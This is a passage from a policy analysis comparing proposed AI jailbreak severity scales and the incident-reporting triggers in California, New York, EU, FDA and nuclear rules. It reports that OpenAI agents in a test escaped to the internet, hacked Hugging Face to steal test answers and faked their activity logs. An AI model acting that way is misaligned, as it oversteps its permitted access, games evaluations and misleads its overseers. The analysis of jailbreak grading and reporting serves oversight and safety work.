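CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its proposal. Universality is the range of requests on which a bypass works, from a single prompt to several domains. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or throughout a long task the model carries out as an agent. "Unlocks" refers to how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion to how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass.

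The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed another scale in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. All three criteria resemble axes in Anthropic's draft.

| What the grader judges | Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
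|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth | Universality | Scope |
| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | Depth | Not among the three that Ferreira names |
| How much work an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| Who can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not among the three that Ferreira names |

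Depth is the most useful addition from CNAS. A bypass that produces one forbidden answer and then stops working gives an attacker much less than one that lasts through hours of work on a real target. Anthropic's draft partly covers this under breadth, noting that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack. But a technique could work on many kinds of question and still fail once the conversation gets long.

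The CNAS axes are also more general than Anthropic's scale, which covers only cyber, because they apply to several domains, including chemical and biological weapons. But they are probably harder to score. When a model reports a software vulnerability, a tester can check whether it exists and run a scanner to see whether existing tools also find it. Judging how much a set of laboratory instructions adds to what someone could find in a library is much harder.

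The Forum modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* separates base metrics, which describe constant qualities of the vulnerability, from threat metrics, which cover what changes over time, and environmental metrics, which cover what is particular to one user's systems. Anthropic's draft adds everything together, even though its factors change at different rates. Breadth probably stays about the same until the developer changes something, but capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time, and discoverability can change within hours.

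In a May issue brief, before the Fable 5 case, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing. They serve different purposes, and a mechanism that mixes them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The same caution applies to severity scales. Anthropic wants a common standard to help developers decide what to fix first, to make launches safer and to explain risks to governments. A low score can justify fixing something else first without justifying a decision not to report the problem.

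### When developers score their own bypasses

Under Anthropic's proposal, outside researchers submit bypasses and the company reviews them. The floor rule limits how low a company can rate a bypass, but it applies only after the company has added up the scores. Each score is a judgment, and a company that scores capability gain at zero doesn't have to score anything else, so a single optimistic judgment can lower a bypass from a serious level to informational.

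Capability gain is also the axis on which a developer is most likely to be biased, because the developer chooses which tools to compare its model with. Five of the eight models that Anthropic used to check the demonstration code were its own. This was not improper, since the models were publicly available, but it means that a company's earlier releases can lower the severity assigned to bypasses in its later ones.

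The draft leaves open whether the comparison includes what rival models do after a bypass. If it does, a developer could argue that anything Grok 4.5 will explain after a bypass is already available, because Grok 4.5 is easy to bypass. That may fairly describe the attacker's position, but it would also mean that one careless company could lower the severity of every other company's bypasses.

Nuclear operators also judge their own plants, but against outside standards, and the NRC keeps a record of the reports they retract. An equivalent record for a severity scale would include each score and the reasons for it, the models and tools compared, and enough detail for others to repeat the test.

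CNAS would go further and give the assessment to CAISI and the NSA. Government testers can try a bypass on several companies' models, which no single developer is well placed to do, and they have no product to protect, but they do have other interests. The administration that called Amazon a highly credible partner had also just imposed export controls based on its report, so it had a reason to avoid rating the bypass CJS-0. The NSA exploits vulnerabilities to collect intelligence as well as helping to defend against them. It would probably be safest for the developer, the person who reported the bypass and a government tester to score it separately, since a large gap between their scores would show where the evidence is thin.

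### When secrecy lowers the rating

Under the draft, a bypass that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, so its total is lower than it would be after publication. This is reasonable because a bypass that honest people keep secret doesn't help attackers.

Nobody can know whether only honest people have a secret technique, and Anthropic's wording adds an avoidable ambiguity. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work "and/or" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A technique that a researcher found in an afternoon and then kept confidential meets both descriptions, and the draft doesn't specify which score applies.

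The Fable 5 case suggests that the question is practical. If CNAS is right that researchers at several companies got past the safeguards within days of release, at least some ways around them were not hard to find. The companies may have used different techniques or shared one, so this doesn't prove that they all found the same technique independently. But scoring the case zero because Amazon was discreet would have been hard to defend.

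CVSS, by contrast, assumes the most severe values when nobody has filled in the threat and environmental metrics, and the score falls only when someone supplies evidence that the danger is smaller. Anthropic could adopt the same default. Discoverability would start at the full score and fall if the reporter showed that the technique had taken months of unusual work, or if the developer searched its records of past requests and found no sign that anyone else had used it.

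Because publication raises the severity rating, a developer that wants low ratings gains from every confidentiality agreement it signs with a researcher. The NRC's security rules require weaknesses to be kept secret, but that secrecy doesn't affect whether they must be reported.

### When ratings expire

Log4Shell is an example of a rating falling because other tools improved. A rating can also rise with no change to the model, for example when somebody publishes the technique. The rating of a single bypass can both rise and fall within a year. The table tracks an invented bypass, assuming that each axis runs from 0 to 4 and that the developer never fixes the weakness.

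| Axis | March: found and kept secret | June: published | September: rival models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 7 | 11 | CJS-0 |

By September the bypass is rated CJS-0, although the developer has repaired nothing. Several models can now do what only one could do in June, so fixing this bypass would no longer make much difference to an attacker. The rating has fallen for that reason, even though more people than ever can get the dangerous help.

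This is the right measure for a developer deciding what to repair next, but it is misleading for a government trying to track the danger. If every developer's models could find critical vulnerabilities and all had poor safeguards, each developer could truthfully rate its own bypasses as informational. CNAS's axis for what a bypass unlocks has the same weakness at its lower end, where capabilities that are already available count as low severity.

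Graders would solve part of the problem by dating every rating, keeping the earlier ones, and recording how dangerous the output is separately from how much it adds to existing tools. They would also need to know when to score a bypass again, for example after its publication, the release of a new model on either side of the comparison, or a discovery that makes an old technique easier to use. Anthropic's draft measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the assessment and sets no date for the next one. A regulator that saw only the September rating in the example would not learn that the bypass had scored 11 points for three months while its instructions were public.

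## Reporting triggers for safeguards under attack

Premise 4 of the argument against the comparison is that nuclear-style criteria would make AI developers report either everything or nothing useful. Whether that is true depends on what triggers a report. Lawmakers and regulators have already tried several triggers for AI, software, medical devices and nuclear security, and the results differ most for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

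Government experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI learned of it, and there was no public sign that anyone had misused it. The case is a good test of reporting triggers. A regulator that never hears about such findings gets very little early warning.

### Harm as the trigger

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers and the public can report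 in confidence.

An incident is critical if it meets any of four descriptions:

- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

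Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers a model's behaviour, not a person's efforts to bypass safeguards. The GPT-5.5 bypass would therefore not be reportable. The theft of a model's weights would not be reportable until somebody was injured, even though a thief can run the model without most of its safeguards. The 24-hour deadline doesn't widen the duty to report, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

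The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A hacker who got past the safeguards and personally directed an attack with the model's help might therefore cause more than $1 billion of damage without creating a reportable incident. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 are meant to prevent this kind of misuse.

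The threshold had its first real test in the summer of 2026. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, essentially to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

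That conclusion is debatable. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests doesn't obviously apply. Perhaps the office judged that the hack didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it had let in. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked the state to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

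New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a critical safety incident, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same four parts as California's, but the reporting deadline is much shorter. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't delay its report by continuing to analyse the problem, which the NRC's 2024 safety guidance allows a nuclear operator to do.

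The legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with a wider trigger. Willkie (2025), a law firm, summarised it as covering incidents that provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A universal bypass of biological weapons safeguards might well have qualified. The wording was open to argument, but it would have given New York some warning before harm occurred, which the present text mostly does not.

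Illinois has a comparable law, SB 315, which METR (2026) includes in its summary of frontier AI rules. According to KPMG, the law's definition of a critical safety incident also includes access to weights that results in death or injury, so a third state now has the same gap.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and others may show compliance another way. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

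Signatories promise to report serious incidents. A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. ALLAI (2025), an AI policy organisation, says the duty applies if a model has caused the harm or "is reasonably suspected to have caused" it, so companies cannot wait for proof. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the EU should hear about a theft before anyone is hurt.

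Still, something bad must already have happened, so a bypass that testers found but nobody used would not count as a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins also finds that the Code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents. This is a common problem. In its comments on a proposed federal framework for AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure.

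### Known exploitation as the trigger

Software regulation offers an earlier trigger that doesn't depend on anyone being hurt. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. The duty began on 11 September 2026, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, an information page from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre.

Freshfields explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers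 submit all of these through one online platform, described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

Testers are not malicious actors, and they usually have the owner's permission. A developer that applied this trigger to AI would not have to report the GPT-5.5 bypass.

The definition also fits hosted AI models better than downloaded ones. It works reasonably well when someone misuses a hosted model, because the system belongs to the developer, who has forbidden the use. But when someone downloads a model and removes its safeguards, the attacker is also the system's owner. The bypass therefore always has the owner's permission, and on a literal reading it would never count as exploited. A rule for AI would have to refer to the developer's terms of use or to the danger of the result.

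According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers need not search their old products for exploited flaws, because the duty to report depends on what they know, but the duty continues after a product loses support. Continuing the duty after support ends would be valuable for AI, since people may keep using downloaded copies of a model for years after its developer has replaced it.

### Uncontrolled risk as the trigger

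Medical device makers must sometimes report a vulnerability even if nobody has exploited it. A federal regulation, 21 CFR part 806, requires them to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about certain corrections and removals of their products, normally within 10 working days of starting one. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), which is nonbinding but still current, explains how the regulation applies to security flaws.

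The guidance separates controlled from uncontrolled risks. A risk is uncontrolled if the existing protections leave an unacceptable chance that a flaw will harm a patient. According to a summary of the guidance by the computer maker Cybernet, manufacturers can fix controlled risks in routine updates without a part 806 report.

Hanson's *CDRH Releases Postmarket Cybersecurity Final Guidance* explains that, under certain conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rule even for an uncontrolled risk. The flaw must not have caused any deaths or serious harm. The manufacturer must tell its customers and offer interim protection within 30 days, fix the flaw within 60, and belong to an organisation through which companies share information about vulnerabilities.

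The GPT-5.5 bypass could be reportable under such a rule, depending on how much dangerous help it gave and how quickly OpenAI fixed it. The exemption rewards quick repair, which seems sensible for a flaw in one manufacturer's pump. But 60 days is far too long for a dangerous bypass, because an attacker could learn of it and use it in an afternoon.

The FDA also had to decide what kind of degradation matters. In its draft, it told manufacturers to assess the risk to a device's "essential clinical performance", while the final text refers to patient harm and excludes the loss of confidential information, according to The National Law Review. AI regulators face a similar choice. They can ask whether a safeguard performs as its developer claimed or whether its failure makes serious harm more likely. The answers differ whenever a safeguard fails without giving attackers anything new.

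### Compensation, effort and severity as triggers

Under the nuclear security rules, a plant must report a minor weakness by telephone unless it put a substitute protection in place in time. By the same test, the GPT-5.5 bypass would be reportable unless OpenAI compensated for it promptly. A bypass that revealed a new way to defeat everything protecting a critical target would be reportable even if OpenAI compensated for it promptly.

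Someone would have to set the time limit for AI. Anthropic needed almost three weeks to train and release a new classifier against the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. Under a three-day limit, the bypass would have become reportable if Fable 5 had stayed on sale with the affected feature unrestricted.

No law yet requires a report when a safeguard takes less effort to break than its developer claimed. SB 53 comes closest. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about either. If a company published a claim that breaking its safeguard takes 1,000 hours, then learned that six were enough, leaving the claim up might eventually break the rule on false statements. But the law doesn't require companies to publish such a figure, and OpenAI hasn't published one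 that the six-hour bypass could contradict.

Even when a developer's claim includes a number, deciding when a finding contradicts it is not simple. Suppose a developer claims that a skilled team needs 1,000 hours on average to find a universal bypass, and the chance of success is the same in every hour. A regulator willing to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm could require a report if the first bypass appeared within about 51 hours of total searching. But if the true average were 200 hours, making the safeguard five times weaker than claimed, the first bypass would appear within 51 hours only about 23% of the time, so the rule would usually fail to trigger a report.

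Raising the cut-off to 1,000 hours would catch the weak safeguard 99% of the time, but an honest developer would have to report 63% of the time. Reporting is a small burden compared with missing a weakness, so the higher cut-off seems better to me than it first sounds.

 That holds only if a report has no automatic consequences for the product.

The last candidate for a reporting trigger is a severity score. No law uses one, and Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is only a draft. If a rule required reports from level CJS-3 (high) upwards, it is unclear whether the GPT-5.5 bypass would qualify. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, so it would score high on breadth. But the testers kept it confidential, which would lower its score, and the result would also depend on what other models could do that month.

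| Trigger | Rule that uses it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Would a bypass that testers found and nobody used be reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | In force | No |
| Harm | RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | In force from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Harm | EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary | No |
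| Known exploitation | Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, then 72 hours | In force for software and hardware products | No |
| Uncontrolled risk | FDA guidance and part 806 | 10 working days from the start of a correction | In force for medical devices; the guidance is nonbinding | Possibly, unless the maker meets the FDA's conditions |
| Uncompensated weakness | Nuclear security rules | 8 hours | In force for nuclear plants | Yes, unless compensated in time |
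| Effort below the claim | None | None | No law | Yes, if the developer claimed enough |
| High severity score | None | None | Draft scales only | Only if the score is high enough |

### The six cases under each trigger

The differences between the triggers are clearer in the six hard cases. The table assumes that the developer knows about the weakness but has not yet dealt with it, that the model could give dangerous help, and that there is no evidence of harm or malicious use.

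| Case | Harm | Known exploitation | Uncontrolled risk | Uncompensated weakness | Effort below the claim | High severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Narrow bypass known to one trusted reporter | No | No | Only if the few answers are dangerous enough | Yes, after the time limit | Not if the claim concerns universal bypasses | Probably not |
| B. Published universal bypass | No | No | Yes | Yes, after the time limit | Yes, unless the claim was very low | Yes |
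| C. Bypass that yields only what other models give freely | No | No | Probably not | Yes, after the time limit | Yes, if the claim covers that material | No |
| D. Patched wording, wider class still open | No | No | Yes, if variants are easy to find | Yes, since the patch is a poor substitute | Yes, if variants are easier to find than claimed | Depends on whether the grader scores the wording or the class |
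| E. Old bypass that works on a new model | No | No | Yes, if the answers are dangerous | Yes, after the time limit | Yes, if the claim covers known techniques | Probably, if the bypass is public |
| F. Filter switched off by mistake | No | No | Depends on the other layers | Yes, after the time limit | Depends on the other layers | Not covered |

The harm and known exploitation triggers make none of the six cases reportable, even a universal bypass that anyone can look up. The AI laws in California and New York use the harm trigger, so the "nothing useful" half of premise 4 is close to true for existing laws. The compensation trigger eventually makes all six cases reportable. The other three triggers separate serious cases from minor ones, so a regulator can avoid both extremes.

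Case C, the bypass that yields only what other models give freely, produces the sharpest disagreement. It breaks a claim that the model would refuse, but it scores CJS-0 because the attacker gains nothing. A reporting rule could settle this by borrowing a test from SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Under this test, a developer could disregard information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. This would prevent each company's weak safeguards from excusing everyone else's.

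Triggers that assume an attacker work poorly for the switched-off filter in case F. There is no attack technique for a severity scale to grade, and as far as anyone knows nobody has exploited the gap, yet the safeguards may have been much weaker for days. The Cyber Resilience Act partly covers this kind of case. Freshfields notes that manufacturers must report severe incidents as well as exploited vulnerabilities, including incidents that "could affect" a product's ability to protect important functions. The triggers based on compensation and on uncontrolled risk handle the case well, probably because nuclear plants and medical devices have always had to deal with equipment that stops working.

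The triggers mostly give the same answer for the old bypass in case E, but they all depend on somebody noticing it. A developer could comply with all of these rules by never testing the old bypasses on a new model.

### Too many reports

The number of reports a rule produces depends heavily on what it counts. For Anthropic's test of its second-generation classifiers, a rule would have produced 198,000 reports if it counted attempts and one if it counted serious findings.

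The number of reports also depends on how a rule counts successful bypasses. FAR.AI found 448 universal combinations of techniques against Grok 4.5, so a rule that treated each combination as a separate event would have generated 448 reports from one study of one model. The combinations drew on only 67 techniques, so grouping them by main technique would have produced at most 67 reports, and grouping them by the fix they needed might have produced far fewer.

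The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file the reports, wants mandatory reporting limited to clearly defined incidents. It argues that near misses, precursors and other lower-risk events can matter for safety but generally belong in voluntary channels. This would reduce the number of mandatory reports, and engineers may speak more freely when they aren't reporting to a regulator. But when a developer shares nothing through a voluntary system, a regulator can't tell whether the developer found nothing, didn't look, or kept its findings to itself.

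A compulsory log like the one nuclear plants keep would be an intermediate option. It would add little work, because a developer that fixes bypasses presumably already keeps some list of them.

### Quiet exploitation

A trigger based on known exploitation produces few reports and leaves little room for argument, but it depends on the developer catching attackers. Suppose a developer's monitoring has a 10% chance of recognising each account that uses a bypass. If ten accounts use it, the developer has about a 65% chance of noticing at least one. If only two do, the chance is 19%. A bypass used by one careful person, who may be the one building a weapon, is therefore less likely to trigger a report than one that has spread widely.

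The real figures could be worse, since a skilled attacker will try to look like an ordinary user. They are close to zero for downloaded models, because the developer doesn't see how anyone uses them.

"No known exploitation" is also ambiguous. A developer could report it after searching six months of records and finding no sign of the bypass, after deleting its records, or without ever searching. The lack of a duty to search is reasonable for a company that sold a million routers and cannot see what happened to them. An AI company that hosts its own model can usually search its records, so a rule could reasonably require it to do so whenever it learns of a serious bypass and to state how far back it searched.

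According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers that early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time the provider becomes aware of it. The Commission therefore expects providers to track and document relevant information beforehand. However, keeping more records of what people ask a chatbot reduces users' privacy, and there would need to be a limit on how long the records are kept.

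### Developers who promise less

A trigger based on claims has a different weakness, because developers write the claims and can make them too vague to trigger a report. SB 53 already encourages vagueness, because a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to break. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

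The law does make it harder for a developer to weaken its claims unnoticed. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If a company had claimed 1,000 hours and wanted to reduce this to 100, everyone could see the reduction and ask why. This doesn't constrain a company that was vague from the start, because it has no specific claim to weaken.

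A regulator could instead use the best test result so far as the baseline and require a report when the effort needed for an attack dropped well below it. This rule would catch a safeguard that had become weaker, whatever its developer had promised, but it would not require a report on a model that had always cost $58 to break. An official minimum avoids this problem, because the developer's own claim then matters only if it is higher. Nuclear plants work in roughly this way, since the owner cannot lower the design basis threat.

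Developers can also avoid reports by not testing. All six triggers depend to some extent on what the developer knows, so the company with the most thorough testers will report the most and may look the least safe. Requiring a minimum amount of testing, including tests of every published bypass, would reduce the advantage of testing less. So would publishing the amount of testing next to the number of findings.

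### A combined rule

No single trigger works well for all six cases, so a regulator could use nuclear-style criteria for unintended lapses, attack-based criteria for bypasses and periodic totals for the rest. The table outlines such a rule, with illustrative deadlines. In it, "the official attacker" means the attacker that a design basis threat for AI would define.

| What the developer finds | What it has to do |
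|---|---|
| Malicious use of a bypass to get dangerous help | Report within 24 hours |
| Theft of a model's weights | Report within 24 hours |
| A lapse during which the remaining layers could not have stopped the official attacker | Report within 24 hours |
| One mistake that disabled several layers | Report within 24 hours, even if already corrected |
| A bypass within the official attacker's reach that gives help throughout a dangerous project | Report within 72 hours, even if already compensated |
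| Any other dangerous bypass that the developer has not compensated for within 72 hours | Report when the 72 hours end |
| Other bypasses and lapses | Record, and include in quarterly totals |

The criteria for lapses closely follow the nuclear safety rules. When a filter is off, the developer assumes that the official attacker strikes during the gap and works out whether the other layers would have stopped the attack. It doesn't have to show that anybody noticed the gap or estimate how likely an attack was. If the filter was off for ten minutes and two other layers were enough, the developer logs the lapse. A mistake that disables several layers has a separate line because, as with common-cause failures in nuclear safety, a company that can switch off three protections with one wrong setting still has a problem after it corrects the setting.

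As in New York, the reporting clock would start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that a bypass has occurred. The developer could withdraw the report later, as nuclear operators do. As in California, information available outside AI models would not count as "dangerous", but information that a rival model also supplies could.

Under this rule, a narrow bypass known to one trusted reporter (case A) would normally go into the totals if the developer compensated for it in time. The published universal bypass (case B) would be reportable within 72 hours if it gave help throughout a dangerous project, and within 24 hours of any evidence of malicious use. Case C would depend on whether a source other than an AI model already offered the same information. In case D, a patch for one wording would count as compensation only if testers who knew the old bypass could not quickly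 find a variant. In case E, the required tests would expose the old bypass before the new model went on sale.

The GPT-5.5 bypass would very probably have been reportable, because it took six hours and kept working in longer sessions in which the model acted as an agent. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 is a less clear case. Anthropic considered it minor, officials considered it dangerous, and nothing in the rule's wording would have settled the disagreement. The rule would at least have given the government the evidence in a standard form within days. Officials could then have decided on a response separately, perhaps after the kind of government assessment that CNAS proposes.

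Quarterly totals would cover what the other criteria leave out. Each developer would report the number of distinct bypasses in each domain, the hours its testers had spent, including those that produced nothing, the time taken to fix each bypass, and whether it had searched its records for earlier use of the bypass. The hours matter because ten bypasses found in 50 hours suggest a much weaker safeguard than ten found in 5,000. A regulator could also see when several companies had recorded the same weakness, which nuclear regulators may miss when each plant keeps its own log.

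California already has a channel that could carry such totals. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries don't cover bypasses by customers, but adding them would not require a new institution. From 2027 the office must also publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents each year. Under the present definition, the first report could be very short. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting laws like SB 53 into practice, discusses both the need to get enough information on serious incidents to the government and how to triage it.

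A fixed list of triggers will miss some events that nobody foresaw. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) warns that models can develop unexpected capabilities after release, which may create new types of incident. Nuclear operators have a category for such events, the unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety. An AI rule could require a report whenever a developer finds its model in a state that its safety case did not cover and that could plausibly matter. This wording is vague, and developers would interpret it differently, but it would have been hard to argue that it excluded the hack of Hugging Face.

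Models with downloadable weights would still be a poor fit, because every dangerous bypass would become reportable after 72 hours and nobody could do much about most of the reports. It makes more sense to require developers to make the case, before release, that these models are safe even without safeguards. Later reports would be useful mainly when someone found that a model was more capable than its developer had thought.

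A central collection of unfixed bypasses would also attract thieves. The guide at cyberresilienceact.eu describes the EU's new register of exploited flaws as an extraordinary target, and the EU lets authorities delay passing on the details. An AI regulator could reduce the danger by asking only for outcomes, effort and affected models in the first report, and inspecting the working technique at the developer's premises if necessary.

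Much of the rule depends on an official definition of the attacker, which doesn't exist yet, and the American experience with cyber incidents suggests that writing one could take years. The parts on quarterly totals, stolen weights, malicious use and mistakes that disable several layers of safeguards don't need that definition. Legislators could adopt those parts first and rely on the 72-hour limit for dangerous bypasses until the attacker is defined.
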